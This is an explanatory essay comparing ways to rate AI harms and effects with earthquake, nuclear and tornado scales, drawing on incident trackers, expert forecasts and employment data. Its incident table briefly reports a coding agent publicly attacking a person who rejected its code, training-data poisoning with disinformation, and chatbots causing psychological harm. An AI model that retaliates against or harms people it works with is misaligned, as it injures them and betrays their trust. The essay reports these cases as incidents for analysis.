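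Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suggest that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Small changes to the anchors could also move a risk across the 10 percent line. They used the scale because they found no better one that covered so many kinds of harm.

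### Six levels from a formula

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do equate different kinds of harm. They define six Harm Severity Levels by numbers of deaths and then translate those into money, lost jobs and other damage. The upper end of level n comes from a formula:

HSL(n) = Round(F₈ × F₉ × … × Fₙ₊₇)

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, ...), each number is the sum of the previous two. The eighth number, F₈, is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700, and level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000. The published table gives the lower end of each level, which should match the upper end of the level below.

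| Level | Upper end by the formula | Deaths in the table | Damage in the table | Out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Marginal but non-trivial | 21 | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ |
| 2, Tragic | 714 | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ |
| 3, Severe | 39,270 | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ |
| 4, Devastating | 3,495,030 | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ |
| 5, Extreme | 503,284,320 | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ |
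| 6, Globally catastrophic | about 117 billion | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people cannot earn a living |

The death figures match the formula at every level. The formula's upper end for level 6 is about 14 times the world's population, so that level has no practical ceiling. Up to level 5, the other columns follow fixed rates of about $10 million and 300 lost jobs per death, with two exceptions that look like errors. At $10 million per death, level 4 should start at $400 billion, not $40 billion. The paper's examples support the higher figure, since they put Katrina at level 3 and a $500 billion loss at level 4. At 300 jobs per death, level 5 should start at about a billion people out of work, not 15,000. An assessor who trusted the printed figure would put a large company's layoffs on the same level as the Second World War. Level 6 also departs from the rate for money, which would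 give $5,000 trillion instead of the printed $400 trillion.

The steps also widen, from a factor of 34 between the ends of levels 1 and 2 to a factor of 144 between the ends of levels 4 and 5. Wisakanto and colleagues justify the widening by arguing that harm from AI can cascade through society, but they chose the starting point to make the levels practical and did not base it on data about how harms are distributed.

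Their levels describe possible harms, so assessors combine each level with a likelihood, much as astronomers do on the Torino Scale. A single death with a more than 1 in 10 chance of happening gets a risk level of 4 out of 9. A global catastrophe with odds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 gets a 7.

### Comparing ranks

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to identify the worst kinds of harm without scoring severity numerically. They argue that precise scores are often arbitrary, because people rate the same incident differently, and that a ranking is easier to defend. Their measure, AIH, uses only the ranks. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) applied it to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker.

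AIH is the area under a curve that plots the incidents from least to most severe. The curve rises with the incidents' level and reaches 1 at the top level, so AIH is larger when more incidents have high levels. Suppose a tracker holds ten scams and ten data leaks, graded for financial loss on the five levels above.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | AIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
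| Scams | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Data leaks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

For the scams, the curve rises from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 percent of incidents, which gives an area of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. It then jumps to 0.8 and rises to 1 over the last 20 percent, which adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, for a total of 0.26. The leaks' higher score makes them look worse, even though by the anchors all ten leaks together cost at most $10 million and the two worst scams cost at least $200 billion.

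The area always equals the average level minus one half, all divided by the number of levels. The scams average 1.8, which gives an area of 0.26, and the leaks average 2.0, which gives 0.30. AIH is therefore a rescaled average, and it treats the steps between levels as equal, as the mean levels on the Technological Richter Scale do. Vei and colleagues come close to saying so when they describe AIH as a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks.

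Ranks alone allow a more limited comparison. If one kind of harm has a larger share of incidents at or above every level, it is worse no matter how large the steps between levels are. Here, all the leaks but only a fifth of the scams reach level 2, while a fifth of the scams and none of the leaks reach level 5. Judging which kind is worse therefore requires deciding how much worse a 5 is than a 2.

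The 2026 paper also has to combine three ratings for each kind of harm, because the tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. It uses Lorenz zonoids, a many-dimensional version of the curve that economists use to show how unequally income is shared. The resulting index is high when incidents are concentrated on a few levels. Environmental harm ranked first with 0.461, just below the 0.462 it would score if every incident were on a single level. Nearly all the environmental ratings are 1, for negligible, so the category came first because almost no incidents harmed the environment. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity. They still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention, but this result gives little reason for that.

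### Ten incidents and an alarm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident is serious enough for officials to act on, and tried them on ten incidents in April 2026. An incident normally has to reach level 4 on the MIT scale and spread across borders to be escalated for an international response. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), trigger escalation at once, even if no one has been harmed. Lesser warning signs lead to an alert.

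| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate | Many small harms counted together |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms counted together |
| Russia's military intelligence agency funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
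| A network of websites planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a person who had rejected its code | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
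| An army used AI to select targets | Discard | Outside the rules' scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The criteria worked best for the first incident, which had a clear beginning, severe consequences and an obvious role for AI. Counting linked incidents together also mattered, because Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak and each image alone would rate only a 2 or 3.

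The Moltbook incident was a near miss, an event that almost caused serious harm. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on someone's account. The actual harm rated a 2 or 3, but if criminals had found the database first, they could have caused harm rated 4 or 5. A scale based only on actual harm would not reflect that danger, just as a scale based on deaths would not have reflected the danger of the Darfield earthquake.

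An earlier severity scale on the AI Incident Database took the opposite approach. Its "severe" level covered cases where a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. That makes near misses visible, but the level doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. Grading actual harm and near misses separately would avoid both problems.

Most laws on reporting AI incidents require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer who discovers a theft usually cannot see what the thieves do with the weights.

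The scale also had no description for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because of the missing descriptions, neither this case nor the Grok images reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity test, which requires a 4. They must have gone beyond the written levels in judging the combined harm, and another team could have decided differently.

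The tracker's new category for psychological harm fills part of this gap. Its June 2026 data still had only ten kinds of harm. But the tracker grades one incident at a time, and its team says it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for changes in the rate instead. Banks expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses rise above a set tolerance. Similarly, an AI company that normally sees 0.07 percent of users at risk might have to report a jump to 0.12 percent. Companies would have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots as they do now.

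The test shows where severity levels fail, but not how often. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problems since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale. It rates the relative severity of events from 0 to 7, and IAEA Bulletin (2008) compares it to the Richter scale. Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* gives its three criteria: the impact outside the plant, the impact inside it, and "defense in depth". The third covers near misses, because it considers how well the safeguards worked and how close the event came to causing harm.

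The Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the Fukushima accident of 2011 both rate a 7, the top level. The geophysicist David Smythe thought this was clearly wrong, because Chernobyl was worse. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, objected that the scale only ranks events and stops at 7, that the IAEA designed it for public relations, and, most seriously, that it confuses magnitude with intensity. He proposed a magnitude for the radioactivity released into the air. His published values follow this formula:

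M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the release in terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second), converted to the equivalent amount of iodine-131 because some substances are far more dangerous to inhale than others. For example, a 1957 fire at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado released 0.78 terabecquerels of plutonium. Plutonium counts 10,000 times as much as iodine-131, so R is 7,800 and the magnitude is 5.2. Even this measure of the cause therefore includes a judgment about effects on the human body.

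Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) gives Chernobyl a magnitude of 8.0. Fukushima rates 7.2 based on a June 2011 estimate of 770,000 terabecquerels, or 7.5 based on an October estimate twice as high. Chernobyl's release was therefore about three to six times as large, a difference the official scale cannot show.

In Smythe's *Nuclear accidents*, the four largest accidents range from magnitude 7.3 to 8.0, and the next largest is 5.2. Smythe suggests that accidents above about magnitude 5 may run out of control. *Of disasters and dragon kings*, a later statistical study with twice as much data, also found a separate class of runaway disasters, both in radiation released and in cost.

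One of Smythe's four is very doubtful. He gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania a 7.9, nearly equal to Chernobyl, although it rates only a 5 on the official scale. The official estimate of the release would give 6.9, but he multiplied that estimate by ten, partly because of disputed studies of cancer among people living nearby. Estimating the cause from its effects is circular, as it was in the volcanic dust index that included temperature. Official accounts also attribute almost all of the release to gases such as xenon, which the body hardly absorbs. Smythe left such gases out when he rated an accident at Tokaimura in Japan, and leaving them out for Three Mile Island would make its magnitude far lower.

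The official scale can be defended well against his main objection, because it was meant to tell the public what response an accident requires, not to measure the release. In AERB's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a table from India's nuclear regulator, level 5 means that authorities will probably need some of their planned countermeasures, and level 7 means that they need all of them and more. Chernobyl and Fukushima both met the level 7 description, and knowing which release was larger would not have helped a family waiting to hear whether to evacuate.

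The official scale also covers harm that isn't reflected in the size of a release. At Tokaimura in 1999, a nuclear chain reaction started in a mixing tank and continued for about 20 hours. Little radioactivity escaped from the building, so Smythe's magnitude is only 1.6, but the official scale rates the accident a 4 because the radiation killed two workers. If a reactor's last backup pump prevented a meltdown and nothing escaped, the official scale could still rate the event as a serious failure of safeguards. Smythe's formula could not give it a magnitude, because the formula uses the logarithm of the amount released, and zero has no logarithm.

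## How well does AI capability predict felt effects?

Incident scales grade harm that has already happened, so anyone preparing for AI's effects has to estimate them from something earlier. For earthquakes, ShakeMap estimates shaking and PAGER estimates losses from the quake's magnitude. Capability is the obvious starting point for AI, but nobody has fitted an equation that predicts the expected effect on a town or an occupation from a capability score.

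Without such an equation, estimates vary widely. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, collects several. The economist Daron Acemoglu thought AI could do only 5 percent of jobs. The consultancy McKinsey thought AI could automate up to 30 percent of American working hours by 2030, and economists at the bank ING put 32 percent of European workers at risk. The figures differ partly because they measure different things, but all three date from 2023 or 2024, when forecasters were looking at much the same models.

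### The links in between

A capable system changes an office or a hospital only if several other conditions hold, including an affordable price and access to the system. The same think-tank paper reports that OpenAI planned to charge $20,000 a month for an agent that could do doctoral-level research, which is more than most researchers earn. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A clinic in Lyon could then no longer use the models, even though their test scores hadn't changed.

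People also have to adopt the system and then change their work to suit it. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical insurance company. Each row gives a share of what remains after the row above.

| Link | Today | Only capability improves | Every link improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: tasks AI can do | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Cost: AI is cheaper than staff | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Access: privacy rules allow it | 50% | 50% | 90% |
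| Adoption: staff use it | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Adaptation: the company reorganizes and hires less | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Effect: work the company no longer hires for | 6% | 9% | 59% |

The effect is the product of the five shares, so today it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6 percent. Raising capability alone from 60 to 90 percent adds only three percentage points. If better AI also improved the other links, for example by explaining itself to staff and redesigning their procedures, the effect would be about ten times as large. Much of the disagreement about how soon people will feel AI's effects is over which of the last two columns is more accurate.

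### Slow diffusion and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

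"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI can't practice every task as fast as it can practice a game. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand practice on real roads. Capability scores also come mostly from tasks that are easy to mark. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but this is weak evidence of how well it can do legal work, where a filing has no single correct answer.

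Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects to take decades even if capabilities keep improving quickly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt this view, nor should a disappointing model make anyone believe it. This is consistent, but it means that testing their thesis requires evidence about the later links, not just capability scores.

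*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, accepts that institutions are slow but argues that this is a fact about institutions rather than AI. A change could take decades and still be larger than the one electricity brought. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can. If it does, slow adaptation by human workers matters much less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a related position, that future systems may solve their own deployment problems, which would make electricity a poor guide.

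The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the skeptics but points out that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of AI's effects. Those arguments give no reason to think that people who expect a transformation are wrong about its direction.

Both sides cite data on how fast AI is spreading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated from older technologies and got a typical adoption time of about ten years for a technology released in 2022. ChatGPT has spread much faster.

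How exceptional AI's spread looks depends on the technology it is compared with. According to EIG, an American research group, the share of employed adults using computers at work rose from about 25 to 50 percent between 1984 and 1997. Social media went from 5 percent of adults to more than 40 percent in five years. The LessWrong essay calls the personal computer an unfair comparison because AI is more like social media or the smartphone. That seems right, since nobody has to buy a new machine to use a chatbot, but it also makes AI's spread look less exceptional.

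Counting users also reveals little about how they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The LessWrong author objects that surveys of adults understate AI use, because they exclude use through companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest users.

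Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at France's central bank, report that in early 2026 about two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those had seen productivity gains. So adoption has been fast and adaptation slow, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account so far. This doesn't show that adaptation will stay slow when the systems are much better.

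Institutions can change some of the limits on AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of those effects, but want to reform the institutions that cause delays. For instance, if AI finds promising drugs faster, clinical trials still take years, and regulators could ask whether some testing can safely go faster. Anyone fitting a relation between AI's capability and its effects would have to refit it whenever a government changed the rules, whereas a seismologist can treat the soil under a town as fixed.

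### Use by country and occupation

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, Canada's 2.9 times, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Claude is only one product, and some countries may prefer others. Still, use per working-age person was about 20 times higher in Singapore than in Nigeria, even though the model and its test scores were the same in both countries.

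These gaps may widen. In a Banque de France (2026) analysis of a survey of euro-area firms, countries where firms had invested more in AI also tended to be those where firms planned to invest more, with a correlation of 55 percent.

Use also varies by occupation and employer. More than a third of the Claude conversations in the Anthropic report concerned computing and mathematics, mostly coding. In France, larger firms use generative AI more, and Genre and Parpais found that it is used mainly in support functions.

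Even one country's adoption rate depends on what researchers count. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. In the same month, firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the labor force. An accountant who never uses AI but whose firm uses it in marketing counts toward only the second figure.

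Even a good adoption figure doesn't settle what the effects will be. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, widespread adoption is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broader economic impact. Some French firms adopted AI without productivity gains, while mathematicians and victims of cyberattacks have felt its effects without widespread adoption.

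### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The ninth round of LEAP, an expert survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, comes closest to giving a cause-to-effect relation for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast harms twice, once assuming slow progress in AI by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The institute defined a global catastrophe as an AI-related event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The table gives the median expert's answers.

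| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.2 |
| Losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| Losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The experts expected capability to matter far more for catastrophe than for crime. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double by 2031 even with slow progress, and to increase by about twice as much with rapid progress.

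These ratios are judgments. Seismologists can fit their equations to thousands of earthquakes of every size, but the panel has only one history, with no AI catastrophe in it, and can't observe how much harm a different rate of AI progress would have caused. At most one of the two scenarios will happen, so no one can check the forecasts for the other, or the ratio between the two. The scenarios are also described in words and don't form a scale, so a forecaster can't use them to work out the losses for a model that scores 180 on Epoch AI's index.

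The ratios may not describe an effect of capability. The scenarios are about AI at the end of 2030, but the experts' forecasts already differ by $6 billion between scenarios for 2026, the year they answered. Some experts may have thought that a world heading for rapid progress would already have better AI in 2026. Others may have treated high losses as a sign of such a world. A conditional forecast combines both kinds of reasoning.

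In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. Applied to the insurance example, their reasoning implies that capability would advance faster than the other links, and that the gap itself is dangerous.

### Mathematics

In 2026, AI changed mathematics within months. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship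 mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the field.

AI capability led to felt effects unusually directly in this case. A computer can check a proof, so mathematicians could rely on one without a regulator's approval or years of trials. AI companies paid for the work and gave away the results. People could also feel the effect without using AI. For example, a doctoral student who had spent three years on one of the 32 problems lost the chance to solve it first.

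Forecasters mainly struggled to predict capability itself. Dan Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Someone who had foreseen the proofs could have predicted turmoil among mathematicians fairly easily.

But the same proofs hardly affected anyone else. Writing just after the Navier-Stokes result, Lambert (2026) asks in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* what percentage of Americans will care about it. Lambert, an AI researcher, had recently taken a few weeks off for his wedding, and during that time he used AI only for searches and creative work such as the seating chart. He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", though he also thinks it is becoming as fundamental to office work as electricity.

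### Employment

Employment is a better test of whether capability predicts felt effects, because economists have scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. These exposure scores measure potential exposure. If capability predicted felt effects well, jobs with high scores should have changed more than jobs with low ones.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This was a 19 percent decline relative to the less exposed groups, up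 from 15 percent a year earlier.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. The exposure score therefore predicted a difference for one age group and almost none for the rest, though programmers aged 24 and 45 work with the same AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience, which would make beginners more vulnerable. The declines in employment also appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their work, so how people use AI predicts these effects better than what it can do.

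French hiring data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

| | United States | France | Canada |
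|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | People employed | Permanent hires | Hiring |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | Young people |
| Exposed jobs | Employment 19% below the level that matches less exposed jobs | About 75,000 fewer hires a year | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring |
| Other evidence | No comparable gap for experienced workers | Departures also fell; heavy AI users' total employment not clearly different | Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

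The figure of 75,000 comes from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hires in office occupations fell 28 percent and that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. The Canadian results come from a Statistics Canada study, as described in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

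The French results also show how total employment can hide an effect that people feel. Suppose a firm normally hires 100 people a year and loses 100. If hires and departures both fall to 70, its headcount stays the same, but 30 applicants who would have been hired are still looking for a job.

Canada's result is a reason to be cautious about the other two. If youth hiring fell in jobs that AI can hardly do, something other than AI probably held it back. That can't be the whole explanation in the United States, where young people's employment in the less exposed jobs grew. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They call their findings descriptive facts and don't claim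 that AI caused the gap.

The net effect on employment is even less certain. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive and so increase demand for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the net effect. In the euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth.

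### Cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in cyberattacks using AI since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The strongest systems were not the main reason. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

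Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate in October was at least seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count includes all breaches by unauthorized access, whether or not they involved AI, and organizations may also have become quicker to report.

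Most victims were affected by a drop in the price of a competent attack, which a forecaster would have missed by watching only the best model's scores. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six or seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity, so by then anyone could download roughly what the leading companies had in March or April. Capability still mattered, but its effect was delayed until it became cheap. The price of the cheapest model that can carry out a standard attack might predict incidents better than the strongest model's score.

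LEAP's question about cybercrime depends on how far AI progresses by 2030, so it may not capture the effect of falling prices. Even if progress is slow, attackers could do much more damage simply because the AI abilities of 2026 have become almost free.

### From small effects back to capability

People also infer AI's capability from its felt effects. They argue that if AI were so capable, everyone would have noticed by now, so it probably isn't. American meteorologists make a similar inference when they rate a tornado's strength from the damage it does, and they can underrate a strong tornado that crosses open land because there is little there to damage.

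Few tornadoes pass close enough to an instrument for anyone to measure their wind directly, so surveyors from the National Weather Service estimate the wind from the damage it leaves. They use the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. It lists 28 kinds of buildings, trees and other objects, with the wind speed that usually causes each degree of damage. If a tornado sweeps a well-built house off its foundation, for example, the surveyors would estimate about 200 miles per hour.

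On May 31, 2013, a tornado 2.6 miles wide, the widest on record, struck near El Reno, Oklahoma. The National Weather Service first rated it EF3 (136 to 165 miles per hour) based on the damage. Days later it raised the rating to EF5 because mobile radars had measured winds of nearly 300 miles per hour. That August it returned the rating to EF3 because surveyors had found no damage that justified a higher one. The tornado had passed mostly over fields, but it killed eight people, all of them in vehicles.

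El Reno was an extreme case, but official ratings often understate a tornado's winds. In 2021 Joshua Wurman and colleagues published winds that truck-mounted radars had measured in 120 tornadoes. Where official ratings also existed, they were on average 1.2 to 1.5 levels too low. Over empty land, surveyors can establish only a minimum wind speed, because there is little for the wind to damage.

AI's small effect on daily life is weak evidence about its capability, because the effect also depends on what AI has to act on. Today's AI has little to act on in family, food and transport, which Lambert lists as nearly untouched, roughly as the El Reno tornado had little to damage in open fields. A lack of growth in national productivity would also be ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that it fits slow integration but also the early part of a "productivity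 J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on reorganizing and see the gains later.

Small effects are better evidence that an AI system is weak when a strong system would have had many opportunities to make a difference. A tornado that crosses a town and breaks only a few branches is probably weak. Similarly, if a company gave a system full access to its work, paid for unlimited use and reorganized its teams around it for two years, and nothing changed, the system would probably be weak at that work.

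Large effects can also mislead if surveyors don't know what caused the damage. A wall that an earlier storm cracked will fall in a lighter wind, and an employer who was going to hire fewer graduates anyway may blame AI. Weak defenses can also make AI's progress look greater than it is. Many of the attackers behind Japan's breach reports between spring and October were using cheaper copies of existing abilities against unpatched systems, so treating those reports as a measure of progress would wrongly suggest that AI had become several times more capable over that period.

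## Which should be scored, and for what purpose?

Capability scores predict AI's effects poorly, and small effects reveal little about capability. Anyone designing a rating has four main options: score capability, score felt effects in each place, publish both scores with a stated relation between them, or replace levels with forecasts of measured quantities such as deaths, losses or hours of work.

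### Scoring the cause

One argument for scoring capability is that a company can test it before deciding whether to release a model, while the effects of public use can't be measured until afterward. Outsiders can also repeat the tests. If capability is closely enough tied to harm, the score can determine when the company must add protections.

Many AI companies already work this way, through "if-then commitments" that trigger a specific response when a model reaches a set capability (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

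The weak premise is that a model's capability is tied to the harm it causes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who the likely attackers are. The thresholds also fit poorly with harms that tests of a model don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights, which can happen even with a mediocre model if, for example, a welfare office uses it to discriminate.

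Other industries limit the risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Such limits share a unit, so regulators can combine them. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. Biology and hacking test scores have no common unit, so regulators can't add them this way.

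Koessler and colleagues reply that companies can use harm to set the capability threshold. A company would state how much risk it accepts, trace the steps from capability to harm, and find the capability at which the risk passes its limit. This keeps the practical advantages of testing, but companies often skip the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI at 10 percent on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because OpenAI's framework defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no probability for it.

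### Scoring felt effects place by place

The argument for scoring effects is that people want to know about them. USGS's *Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* calls intensity more meaningful to nonscientists than magnitude, because it describes what happened where they are. AI's effects also vary between places that have access to the same models. If observers can grade those effects consistently, a table of grades by occupation or region would be more useful than a single global number.

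Researchers have proposed parts of such a table. Gomez and colleagues want incident ratings to reflect who was harmed, since a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) looks for measurable indicators of how vulnerable and resilient a society is to advanced AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add the premise that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They still value capability thresholds, which they consider necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact, and plan to base an early warning system on them.

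The main objection to scoring AI by its felt effects is that they arrive too late and have unclear causes. Grading the damage from an engineered pandemic would not help prevent it. Few people doubt why a chimney fell during an earthquake, but a firm that lays off designers may have done so because of AI, high interest rates or a lost client.

For some purposes, neither problem matters much. In October 2026, US Senate Democrats introduced a bill under which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Fear of AI prompted the bill, but the extension would depend on the unemployment rate, whatever caused it. This approach works for harms that money can partly repair, but not for mass deaths, where officials need a warning before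 there is any effect to grade.

### Publishing both, with a stated relation

Forecasters and officials can also publish the cause, the effects and the rule that connects them. Weather services have moved in this direction. According to PreventionWeb, the World Meteorological Organization's 2015 guidelines are based on the premise that people need to know what the weather might do as well as what it will be. Accurate forecasts had not been enough, because officials and the public often didn't understand the likely impacts.

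Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose such a relation for the misuse of AI. For each route an attacker could take:

expected harm = N × P × h

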